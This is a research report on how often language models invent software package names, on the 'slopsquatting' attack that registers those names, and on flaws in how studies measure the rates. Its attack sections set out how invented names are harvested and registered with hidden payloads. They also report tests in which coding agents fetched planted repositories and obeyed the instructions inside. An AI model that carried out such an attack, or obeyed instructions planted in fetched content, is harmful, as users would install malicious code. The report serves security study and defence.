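# Importing Phantoms: a study of how often language models invent software package names, and how attackers can use them

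## How an invented package name becomes an attack

*Importing Phantoms* is a January 2025 study of how often large language models write code that depends on software packages that do not exist. Arjun Krishna of the University of Waterloo and Erick Galinkin, Leon Derczynski and Jeffrey Martin of NVIDIA tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust. The share of responses containing such packages ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. The researchers also described how an attacker could use the invented names to get malicious code onto other people's computers.

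### Packages, registries and names that do not exist

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a program can install and import. Programmers seldom write their own code to read a spreadsheet or resize a picture, because someone has usually published a package that does it. Most packages are kept in a package registry, a public index from which anyone can install them by name. Python's registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Rust's is crates.io. Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) that anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a first upload.

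To use a package, a programmer first installs it with a command such as `pip install` or `npm install`, which fetches whatever the registry holds under the name given, and then imports it in the program. The import name can differ from the install name. For example, programmers install the Python imaging package Pillow but import it as PIL. Import names are not reserved, so two unrelated packages can use the same one, and an import line alone is not enough to identify the package. Installation matters most for security because it can run the package author's code before the programmer has used the package.

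A language model writes code by predicting what text is likely to come next. It does not check a package registry unless someone has connected it to one. Package names follow common patterns, so a model that has learned them can produce a plausible name for a package that does not exist. Researchers call this a package hallucination.

Simpler explanations account for only a minority of invented names. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, examined 76,489 invented Python names. Only 133 belonged to packages that had been removed from PyPI, so deleted packages explain very few of the inventions. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages. About 13% were within two characters of a real Python package's name, while nearly half were six or more characters away from the closest one. Churilov points to overextended naming conventions as one source.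 For instance, the JavaScript framework Ember uses names such as `@ember/service` for parts of its main package, and models generate instructions to install those parts separately.

### The attack, step by step

*Importing Phantoms* illustrates the attack with the name securehashlib, which resembles hashlib, a module that comes with Python and computes short fingerprints of data. An attacker repeatedly asks a model for code across many tasks and collects every package name that the registry does not list. If securehashlib is among them, the attacker registers it and uploads a package that does what its name suggests but also contains a hidden payload. Later, another user asks a model for help with a similar task, gets code that imports securehashlib, and installs the package. The payload runs, but the program also works as expected, so the user has little reason to look closer.

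The attacker never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Registering a package is free, so the only expense is finding names, and Churilov puts the cost of collecting about 200,000 responses from five models at roughly $1,160. The model doesn't have to tell the user to install anything either. Spracklen and colleagues found explicit install commands in only 7% of the output they collected. More often, the user would see an import fail, then install a package of that name or ask the model which package was missing. Checking the registry at that point would not reveal that the model invented the name, because the attacker has already registered it.

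In what security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that language models tend to invent, so that people or agents who trust the model install the package. Two older attacks also work by getting someone to install the wrong package. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name a character or two away from that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. Dependency confusion exploits the way a company's own tools are set up. The company keeps a private package on an internal server, the attacker publishes one with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, and the installer picks the public copy. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) recounts how the researcher Alex Birsan used dependency confusion to get into more than 35 large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, before publishing the method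 in 2021.

A victim of slopsquatting types the invented name correctly, and that name doesn't have to resemble a real package's name. A typosquatter can list targets using only the names of popular packages, but that list would miss most of the names that models invent. Nesbitt thinks slopsquatting and dependency confusion could merge if a model trained on leaked company code suggested a private package name that an outsider had registered publicly. He calls the idea speculative and knows of no case.

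### Early warnings, and a name for the problem

The first public warning came in June 2023 from Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber. For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023), he asked ChatGPT popular programming questions and checked every package it recommended. More than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, produced at least one package that nobody had published, as did more than 80 of 227 about Python. Lanyado also played both attacker and victim. After ChatGPT recommended a nonexistent npm package called arangodb, he published a package under that name. He then asked a similar question as the victim, got the same recommendation and installed the package, which sent the computer's name and a file path to his server.

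In that simulation, one person played both roles. To test whether strangers would install a package with an invented name, Lanyado published an empty one on PyPI in December 2023 as huggingface-cli, a name models had repeatedly recommended. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. Lanyado, by then at Lasso Security, reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* in March 2024 that huggingface-cli had received more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months.

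Press accounts from the same week disagree about that number. Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface* gives more than 32,000, while Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency*, quoting The Register, gives more than 15,000. Lanyado's own figure is first-hand, but it is unclear how many of the downloads resulted from a model's suggestion. A genuine tool called huggingface-cli exists, and users install it under the package name `huggingface_hub`, so a person who knew the tool could guess the wrong install command without a model's help. The article *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* raises the same doubt about where the downloads came from. Some users certainly got the name from other people. According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project of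 the Chinese company Alibaba, told readers to install Lanyado's package. The experiment therefore established that an empty package under a plausible name can spread widely, but not how much of the spread began with a chatbot.

The word "slopsquatting" was coined in April 2025, after *Importing Phantoms* appeared. The open-source developers Andrew Nesbitt and Seth Larson were discussing the error logs of package registries, which record a failed request each time someone tries to install a package that does not exist. An attacker who saw those logs would know exactly which invented names people were trying to use. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson combined "slop", slang for careless machine-made content, with "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon, and Willison (2025) quoted the definition on his blog on 12 April.

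### Do models repeat the same names?

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it more than once. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already led to an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times. In 39% of cases it never came back. Few names fell between always and never recurring, so an attacker can identify the stable ones by repeating a prompt a few times.

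The stable names appear to be ones to which the model assigns high probability. When the researchers set the models to discard less probable words, the hallucination rate rose slightly. The repetition test measures the best case for an attacker because it used only prompts that had already produced an invented name and repeated them word for word. A real victim would phrase the request differently. Lanyado's 2024 figures are lower. He asked 20 such questions 100 times each and reported repetition of 14% to 24%, depending on the model.

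An attacker cannot know which model a victim uses, so an invented name is also more useful if several models produce it. In Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 data, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned were invented, and all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

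Those 104 shared names are a small part of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42%. Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a registered package, so they look more like typing errors than the 2024 inventions did. Churilov suspects that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials and forum posts. If so, one company could correct its own model and the others would still invent the same names.

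Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, 53 of them open to registration, and both figures still circulate. The fourth version, of November 2026, replaces the 127 figure and drops the 53. It checks names against the live registries instead of old lists, and it removes 26 entries that were correct import names of real packages, the same problem as with Pillow and PIL. The 53 came from reviews of the earlier list by PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. Socket's review still applies to the npm names, 12 of which are open to registration. Attackers can't register the other four because they use a prefix that belongs to the Ember project. There is no such count for the revised PyPI names. Lanyado found the same limit in 2024 with Microsoft's .NET platform, whose registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google" for their owners.

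### Does anyone register them?

An accident allowed Churilov to test whether publishing a list of invented names attracts squatters. On 29 April 2026 he sent his list of shared names in confidence to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day he published it by mistake in the paper's online repository, where it stayed until 7 November. He had never published the other invented names in his data, so he could check whether squatters had taken the listed names more often than similar unlisted ones. He wrote down his analysis plan before checking any registry.

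Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names. They registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. The main comparison was between published names and unpublished names that four of the five models invent, matched for frequency and length. In that comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower to 2.5 points higher for published names, so publication is unlikely to have had a large effect on registration.

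This was a weak test of the effect of publishing the list, though. With so few names, the study could reliably have detected only a jump from 1% to about 10.5% or more. Hardly anyone seems to have seen the list, either. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and one outsider copied the repository. A list that had spread through criminal forums might have produced a different result.

Twenty-two of the 25 names now carry packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, so what people did with those names is unknown. One name is a declared reservation, and another, the published name, leads to an empty package. The last, on npm, contained malware, which npm has since removed. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration alone does not prove an attack.

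At least 23 names that the five models suggested had hosted malware before the test began, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed those packages, but the models still recommended the names. The records do not show why the original attackers chose them, and some may have been ordinary typosquats unrelated to language models. Whatever a name's origin, a new attacker has reason to try to take it over if models still recommend it.

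### Does anyone install them?

The best-documented case since huggingface-cli began in October 2025, with no attacker involved, when a developer added 47 machine-written "skills" (text files containing task instructions for AI agents) to a public code repository. At least two of them included an instruction to run an npm package called react-codeshift. Nobody had published a package by that name, which blends the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other developers copied the files, one of them translated the instructions into Japanese, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) describes finding the name while searching for unpublished package names at the security company Aikido, and registering it himself on 14 January.

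The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and scanners fetch everything. Downloads of an unused package then drop to zero, but this one kept getting between one and four a day, for a total of 12 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files. That is the most likely explanation, but download counts don't identify who is downloading, and 12 is a small sample. The case is stronger evidence of how a name spreads, because a single unchecked batch of files put an invented package into hundreds of projects without anyone needing to ask a model the same question twice. Nobody was harmed, and Eriksen's package now prevents anyone else from registering the name.

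Similar attacks have also worked on agents in controlled tests. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried a related attack in which the invented name belongs to a code repository or a skill instead of a registry package. A user who wants a copy of a project such as librepods usually gives only its name, so the assistant has to supply the account that owns it. Models made up the owner for 92% of recent popular projects. The researchers identified the most common wrong addresses, registered them, and filled them with written instructions for the agent.

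Six coding assistants fetched the planted repository and followed its instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts. Windsurf, the most exposed, fetched it in all 20 trials and followed the instructions in 13. Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched it in 7 of 20 and followed them in 5. General-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw, which the team tested with planted skills, failed in 40% to 100% of trials. Each figure rests on only 10 or 20 attempts, and the harm came from text that the agent followed, not from code that runs on installation, so the percentages do not apply to packages. They do show that an agent will often fetch something that exists only because a model guessed its name, without a person checking the name first. The team told the affected companies before publishing.

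All of these installations came from researchers' experiments, which used harmless packages or test machines. Evidence of criminal use is much weaker. The npm package with malware in Churilov's data shows that someone put malicious code under a name that models invent, but not that the person knew this or that a model led anyone to the package. An episode of the OpenSourceMalware show describes a case in which attackers did exploit an invented name, Events Channel. This npm package had 168,000 downloads and was still online after people reported it. As with huggingface-cli, the download count does not separate developers misled by a model from those who found the package another way.

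## How the study counted hallucinated packages

Every rate in *Importing Phantoms* is a percentage of 455 responses. Krishna et al. (2025) combined seven request stubs (short ways of asking for code) with 13 coding tasks to make 91 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of the 11 models five times per programming language, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. This produced 455 responses per model and language, or 15,015 across all models and the three languages. The lowest published rate, 0.22%, is one response out of 455, and the highest, 46.15%, is 210.

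### From a prompt to a score

One task concerns the Tektronics 4051, a 1970s desktop computer whose maker spells its name Tektronix. The researchers sent all the prompts with garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses. In garak, a probe sends prompts of one kind and a detector scores the responses. Each programming language has its own probe and detector for package hallucination.

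Suppose a model answers the Tektronics prompt with a Python program that imports numpy, a real package for numerical work, and tek4051, which does not exist. The detector uses regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to find the import lines and extract the two names. It then looks up each name in a list of packages from the language's registry. The study's lists had 3,391,235 entries for npm, 604,814 for PyPI and 169,823 for crates.io. The response scores 1 because tek4051 is missing from the PyPI list, and would have scored 0 if both names had been there.

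Krishna (arjun-krishna1 on GitHub) posted a trial run in *Package hallucination*, a change to garak that he proposed in October 2024. He gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each of the 91 Python prompts three times, and 10 of the 273 responses (3.66%) failed.

### Why a package that exists can still count

The study counted a package as hallucinated if it was not in the registry by the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the model's training data. If the developer had not published a cutoff, the researchers used the date 90 days before the model's release.

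Under this definition, a package that anyone can install today may still be a hallucination. For example, suppose a model's training data ends in December 2023. If someone registers securehashlib in June 2024 and in September the model writes code that imports it, the model most likely made the name up, because the package did not exist when the training data ended. A lookup in the current registry would miss this.

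In his 2026 measurements, Churilov instead compares the package's creation date with when the model produced the name, so he would count securehashlib as real in this example. The study's rule is better for measuring what a model invents, while Churilov's shows which names an attacker could still have registered at the time of the response.

Both approaches need accurate dates. In their detector documentation, garak's developers warn that a package list older than the model's training data will produce false alarms, because the training data may include real packages missing from the list. A list newer than the training data will hide some hallucinations. The 90-day fallback has a similar weakness. If a model's training data ended a year before its release, any invented name that someone registered in the following nine months would be wrongly treated as a package that existed when the training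 data ended.

### Counting responses or counting names

The package hallucination rate (PHR) is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucinated package. Spracklen and colleagues used a mention-level rate, which is the number of hallucinated package names divided by the number of all package names a model mentions. Churilov reports both kinds.

Take an answer that names five packages, one of them invented. PHR counts the whole answer as a failure, so the rate for that answer alone is 100%. The mention-level rate is one in five, or 20%. What happens when nine more answers join it depends on how many packages they name:

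| Answers | PHR | Mention-level rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer naming five packages, one invented | 100% | 20% |
| The same answer, plus nine that each name five real packages | 10% | 2% |
| The same answer, plus nine that name no packages | 10% | 20% |

Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how many packages the answers name, so the difference between the study's 46.15% and the 3.6% to 5.0% of mentions that Churilov found is not evidence of progress.

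The last row of the table also shows that PHR counts an answer with no imports as clean, whether the model solved the task without outside packages, described a solution in prose or refused to help. In Churilov's data, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate of the five models, 5.02%, but the lowest share of responses with an invented package, 2.15%. It refused, or returned no usable code, for 31.51% of the prompts. Excluding those responses would raise the 2.15% to about 3.1%. A model can therefore get a low PHR by writing less code as well as by inventing fewer package names.

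### Thirteen tasks, several of them obscure

There are only 13 tasks, so each one supplies 35 of the 455 responses, or 7.7%. Several are far from everyday programming. These include the tasks about the Tektronics machine, Query/400, a reporting tool for IBM's older business computers, and StrombergDB, a database that appears to be fictional. If StrombergDB does not exist, any package a model invents for it is an induced hallucination, in which the prompt asks for something that does not exist. In a natural hallucination, the model invents the name unprompted. PHR counts both types together.

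A model that always invented a package for StrombergDB, and never for anything else, would have a PHR of 7.7%. The model with the 0.22% rate must have avoided inventing a package for StrombergDB in at least 34 of every 35 attempts. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how they respond to a false premise, which is a different skill from remembering package names.

The small number of tasks also makes the rates less precise than they would be with 455 independent responses, which would give the 46.15% rate a 95% margin of error of about ±4.6 percentage points. The responses aren't independent because they share tasks and wording, and each prompt appears five times. Spracklen and colleagues found that a prompt that has produced an invented name once often produces it every time, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would.

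Later studies indicate how much the choice of prompts matters. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested six models on 189 prompts from BigCodeBench, a collection of realistic Python tasks, and on 100 prompts about niche or invented libraries. On the realistic tasks, modern coding models had a hallucination rate close to zero after the researchers allowed for import names that differ from package names. Churilov found higher rates. Across his five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented when the prompts came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% when a language model had written them.

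*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found a much wider range when it gave 300 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers. Its system checked each answer for suspicious packages and gave the model one retry if it found any. The model failed both times on 73.3% of the 30 prompts in the hardest category, but on none of the 20 data-engineering prompts. *Importing Phantoms* gave every model the same tasks, so its rates are useful for comparing models on those tasks, but not for estimating how often a programmer with ordinary requests will encounter an invented package.

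### Correct imports that look invented

The extractor reads import names, while the registry lists contain package names. When the two differ, as with PIL and Pillow, a detector that looks up the import name on PyPI will flag correct code if nobody has registered that name. If someone has registered it for another package, the detector will happen to accept the line.

In his fourth version, Churilov found that 906 of the 7,955 mentions he had originally counted as invented, or about 11%, were correct imports of real packages. The number ranged from 144 to 207 across his five models. This was his largest correction for every model, ahead of those for names that had appeared in the registry after he obtained his package lists and for names that no registry would accept. Some errors probably remain, because the mapping he used covers only about 1,157 common import names.

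The 11% does not apply to *Importing Phantoms*, which used different prompts, models and extraction code. PHR could be more sensitive to the problem, because one misread name makes an otherwise clean response count as a failure. If a model used the same mismatched import in every answer to one task, its PHR could rise by up to 7.7 percentage points even if it invented no packages.

While building their detector, Raj and Sahu saw how far such errors can distort a count. Their first version searched the whole response, including the English text, and treated words such as "github" and "python" as packages. With that version, Llama 3.1 8B ran out of attempts on 79% of prompts. The figure fell to 57% after they restricted the search to code and improved the extraction, and to 30% after they added a table matching 24 import names to their packages. The prompt sets only partly overlapped, and they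 also updated the software behind their classifier in the last step, so the table does not explain all of the second drop.

Even the final version seems to contain the same error, because it consults the table only when PyPI has no package under the import name, and PyPI does have one called pil. Raj and Sahu report that half of their 179 flagged names were already on PyPI, and describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. However, 54 of those 90 flags were for pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, which are all correct import names for well-known packages. `import PIL` is correct in a program that uses Pillow, regardless of who owns the name pil on PyPI. A flag on one of these names would be justified only if the model had told the user to install a package under that name.

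garak does deal with a related problem in Python. Its detector accepts the modules that come with the language, so it does not flag a line such as `import json`. The current documentation describes no table that matches import names to package names. For JavaScript it mentions only the npm list, not the modules built into Node.js. That gap may matter little, since Churilov looked for built-in modules among his supposed hallucinations in both languages and found none. JavaScript programs also normally import a package under the name used to install it, so the mismatch is mainly a problem for Python and Rust.

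### Extra difficulties in Rust

Rust packages are called crates, and researchers can mistake a real crate for an invented one in several ways. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, started with the names on crates.io. They added five crates that come with the language, such as `std` and `core`, and the crates that belong to the Rust compiler. They also searched the crates' code repositories for crates whose name in a program differs from the published one.

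Rust names can also differ in punctuation, because crate names use hyphens while import paths use underscores, according to the documentation of a Rust import extractor on pkg.go.dev (2026). For example, programmers install `tokio-util` but write `tokio_util` in their code. A detector that compares the two spellings literally will report a real crate as missing. The current garak documentation does not mention any conversion between them.

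Extracting package names is also harder in Rust. Krishna (2024) explained in *probe*, the proposal that added the Rust test to garak, that a Rust program can use a crate without an import line by writing its name before a double colon, as in `rand::random`. He therefore included a pattern that captures any word before a double colon. Rust uses the same punctuation for modules and types, so from `std::collections::HashMap::new()` the pattern would take "collections" and "HashMap" as well as "std". It would also take the name of any type that the program defines and uses this way.

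Without a further filter, that pattern would flag a large share of ordinary Rust programs. No model had a hallucination rate above 46.15% in any language, which suggests that the researchers removed most of the wrongly flagged names or changed the pattern. A smaller error could still have raised the Rust figures.

An attack through an invented crate also takes an extra step compared with one through an invented Python package. Zheng and colleagues point out that naming a crate in source code does not download it. The programmer, or an agent, must first add it to a separate file called `Cargo.toml`. The study's Rust rates therefore measure mistakes in code that could lead someone to install a malicious crate, but only after that step.

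### Which version of garak?

The paper does not give a garak version, so it is impossible to tell exactly how the tool handled import names, built-in crates or hyphens in the study. The piwheels page for *garak* lists three versions released close to the study's publication, on 31 October 2024, 19 December 2024 and 30 January 2025. The current documentation does not resolve the question either, because it dates the Rust package list to 7 March 2025, after the paper came out.

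Krishna's October 2024 proposal for garak added the date on which each package first appeared, but a reviewer noted that the code did not yet use these dates. Current versions have a setting for the model's training cutoff date, which is empty by default. Anyone repeating the study's measurement with garak has to supply a date for each model, or the detector will accept packages that first appeared after the model's training data ended.

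## Hallucination rates by language and by model

In *Importing Phantoms*, 20.87% of all responses contained at least one hallucinated package. JavaScript had the lowest average hallucination rate of the three languages and Rust the highest.

| Language | Responses with a hallucinated package | All responses | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JavaScript | 737 | 5,005 | 14.73% |
| Python | 1,158 | 5,005 | 23.14% |
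| Rust | 1,238 | 5,005 | 24.74% |
| All three | 3,133 | 15,015 | 20.87% |

Hallucination rates vary far more between models, from 0.22% to 46.15%, than between languages. These rates are for 2024 models and do not describe the coding assistants of late 2026.

The researchers link hallucination rates to programming language, model size, coding specialisation, benchmark scores and the wording of the request. Some of these links are weaker than the paper suggests. The counts in the table and the figures called "recalculated" below were worked out for this report from published rates.

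### Is JavaScript safer than Python?

The Python rate is 8.4 percentage points above the JavaScript rate. That gap is small for a test with so few tasks, because a single task that every model failed in Python and passed in JavaScript would account for 7.7 points of it. Misread import names may also have raised the Python rate.

Two larger studies differ on which language has the higher hallucination rate. Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They searched each answer for install commands, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages would help with the original task. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those names were invented. The average rate was 15.8% in Python and 21.3% in JavaScript. The rate was higher in JavaScript for all 14 models tested in both languages.

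Churilov found the opposite in 199,840 responses to the same prompts. All five newer models invented a larger share of package names in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the difference remained after he removed correct import names from the count.

A fourth study, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent order among languages. The researchers asked eight small open models to list useful packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. Four models hallucinated packages more often in JavaScript than in Python, three did so less often, and one had the same rate in both.

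| Study | Unit | Python | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Importing Phantoms*, 11 models | Responses | 23.14% | 14.73% | 24.74% |
| Spracklen and colleagues, 16 models | Mentions | 15.8% | 21.3% | not tested |
| Djire and colleagues, 8 models (recalculated averages) | Mentions | 22.2% | 23.4% | 38.2% |
| Churilov, 5 models | Mentions | 4.38–5.95% | 1.67–2.93% | not tested |
| Churilov, 5 models | Responses | 3.85–5.88% | 0.59–1.11% | not tested |

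Researchers have used the size of npm to explain both higher and lower hallucination rates for JavaScript. According to Churilov, Spracklen's team attributed the higher rate to npm's larger and more fragmented set of names. The argument for a lower rate is that a made-up name is more likely to match a real package in a larger registry. Both effects may exist, but npm was the larger registry in every study, so its size alone cannot explain why the order changed. If made-up names often match real packages, some of JavaScript's low rate comes from lucky guesses, and the matching packages may do something unrelated to the task.

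Churilov suggests, but did not test, that newer models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's, which mix hyphens, underscores and dots. The way researchers collect names could also matter. Churilov and Krishna's team took them from the models' answers, while Spracklen's team got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. But Spracklen's data also include install commands that the models wrote unprompted, and among those JavaScript was still worse than Python for 10 of the 14 models, so the collection method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

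### Is Rust worse than both?

The gap between Rust and Python in *Importing Phantoms* is 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to rank them given how easily a detector can misread Rust code. Djire's team found better evidence that Rust is harder. All eight models they tested had a higher hallucination rate in Rust than in either Python or JavaScript. The models listed packages instead of writing programs, so the researchers did not have to extract crate names from Rust's double-colon paths.

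Zheng and colleagues took names from Rust code. They ran six models on 2,794 tasks and classed 22.23% of 48,494 crate mentions as hallucinated. By their analysis, 45.47% of the hallucinations were real Rust modules that the model had referred to incorrectly, such as `thread`. Without these, the rate would be roughly 12%.

Some of the remaining names look like extraction errors. The ten most frequent "invented" crates include trefcell, tu32, ttcplistener, thashset and tpoll. Each is the name of a standard Rust type with an extra "t" in front, as would happen if a program read the tab code `\t` as a letter. These five names account for 1,348 of the hallucinations in the study. Rust rates taken from source code are therefore probably too high, and the overcount could hide real differences between models.

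### Do larger models invent fewer packages?

In *Importing Phantoms*, larger models tended to hallucinate less often. The correlation between hallucination rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.593, on a scale where −1 is a perfect downward straight line and 0 is no linear relationship. The p-value was 0.00028, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if size and hallucination rate were unrelated.

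That p-value is too small because the calculation treats 33 rates, one for each model in each language, as independent, even though a model's three rates come from the same training and the same number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns). Using the 11 model averages instead gives a stronger correlation, about −0.74, but weaker evidence for it, with a p-value of about 0.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to −0.25, so the true relationship could be very strong or fairly weak.

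Size is also a poor guide to individual models. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had an average rate of 22.78% (311 of 1,365 responses), against 15.24% (208 of 1,365) for the version with 8 billion. Three models with 70 billion parameters, all built on Llama 3.1, ranged from 1.76% to 22.78%. Because they share a size and a base, the difference probably comes from later training, which teaches a model how to respond to requests. That training may have taught the best of the three to remember package names more accurately or to use fewer outside packages.

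Other studies have compared different sizes within the same model family, with mixed results. In the data from Spracklen and colleagues, the hallucination rate of the DeepSeek coding models fell with size in JavaScript, from 27.45% with 1.3 billion parameters to 24.06% with 6.7 billion and 17.12% with 33 billion. In Python, the smallest model had the lowest rate, at 13.63%, and the other two were both near 16.5%. Among the general CodeLlama models, the middle size had the lowest rate in both languages.

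Djire and colleagues report a larger effect of model size. In each of the three families where they tested two sizes, the larger model's hallucination rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. Much of this gap comes from a few very long lists of package names, which carry more weight because the rate pools names from all prompts. When the researchers averaged the rates for each prompt instead, the gap shrank to between 1.7 and 6.1 points.

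Models also tend to invent more packages when their word choice is more random. With ordinary sampling, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 invented 35.1% of its Python packages, and the 3-billion-parameter version invented 21.2%. When both always chose the most probable next word, their rates were almost equal, at 14.9% and 15.3%, though the larger model still had the lower rate in Ruby and Rust. In Spracklen's tests, more randomness also raised the rate, slowly at normal settings and steeply at extreme ones. At the maximum setting, GPT-3.5 reached 31.8% and GPT-4 only 8.9%.

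Zheng and colleagues found no effect of model size on hallucination rates in Rust. Six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all had rates between 18.78% and 21.62%. Extraction errors in the study may have contributed to this similarity, since a misread type name counts as a hallucination whatever the model's size.

Among the newer commercial models, Churilov found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented package names less often than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 3.63% of mentions against 4.09%. He first suggested that Haiku had used extended thinking, a mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers, but withdrew this after finding that neither model had used it. He has no other explanation. Of all the distinct names the two models invented, only about 18% came from both.

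Overall, very small models do tend to invent more packages, but a programmer choosing between two particular models can't rely on size.

### Coding models and benchmark scores

The coding models in *Importing Phantoms* had higher average hallucination rates than the general-purpose ones, but the difference is not reliably significant. The two groups contain only 11 models in total, so one or two unusual models can change the result.

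Spracklen's data do not show a consistent difference between coding and general-purpose models either. Among its models with about 7 billion parameters, the coding models DeepSeek and CodeLlama had hallucination rates in Python of 16.61% and 26.12%. The general-purpose models OpenChat and Mistral fell between them, at 18.31% and 20.71%. Extra training on Python made almost no difference to the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama. The general version had a rate of 21.15%, and the Python version had a rate of 20.97%.

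*Importing Phantoms* also singles out Mamba-Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, as better than other models of its size. The study's results show this advantage only in Rust, not in Python or JavaScript.

Importing Phantoms suggests using HumanEval scores as a rough guide to how often a model will invent packages. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, which researchers grade by running the model's code. Across the ten models with a score, the correlation with the hallucination rate is −0.79, so models that solve more problems tend to invent fewer packages. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.95 to −0.32.

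For MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, the paper reports a much weaker correlation of −0.29, but recalculating it from the paper's own table of results gives about −0.70. The two benchmarks therefore predict hallucination about equally well. Spracklen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024, with the GPT models having both the best coding scores and the lowest hallucination rates.

These results don't establish that better coding ability causes models to invent fewer package names. Larger models tend to score higher on benchmarks, and ten models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of coding ability. The range of packages a model draws on may also matter, since Spracklen's team found that models with a smaller range invented fewer names. A model that mostly recommends well-known packages has fewer chances to get a name wrong.

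### Requests that contain a false name

*Importing Phantoms* reports that induced hallucinations, in which the prompt asks for something that does not exist, occurred at nearly twice the rate of natural ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives no figures for the comparison, which rests on few attempts.

Later studies found effects in the same direction. When Djire and colleagues added made-up package names to their prompts, hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. Ruby had the highest rates of the four languages, at 80.9% to 95.2%. Raj and Sahu found that Llama 3.1 8B also failed far more often on prompts designed as bait than on routine ones, although it refused 6 of 10 requests that directly asked for a bait package.

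Induced hallucinations, where the prompt already contains the false package name, are less useful to an attacker than natural ones. With a natural hallucination, the attacker only has to wait for someone to ask an ordinary question. With an induced one, the victim must already have got the name from somewhere, such as the copied skill files that spread react-codeshift, and the model repeats an error instead of creating one. A rate that combines both kinds overstates how often ordinary requests lead to invented packages.

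### From 2024 models to 2026 models

The best-known figures on package hallucination are also from 2024. Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of commercial models' package mentions were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team chose the models that were leading when the project began in February 2024.

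The gap between open and commercial models may reflect size and developer as much as whether a model was open. All three commercial models were OpenAI's, while most of the open ones had between 1 and 34 billion parameters. The researchers also ran the open models in a compressed form that fits on cheaper hardware.

By April 2026, Churilov found a much lower rate for the one open model he tested, DeepSeek V3.2. Its rate was in the middle of the commercial models' rates.

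| Model | Share of mentions | Share of responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The differences among Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini in the share of mentions are small enough to be due to chance. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model Churilov tested. He requested V3.2 through the company's service, but some responses were labeled as a newer model, V4 Flash.

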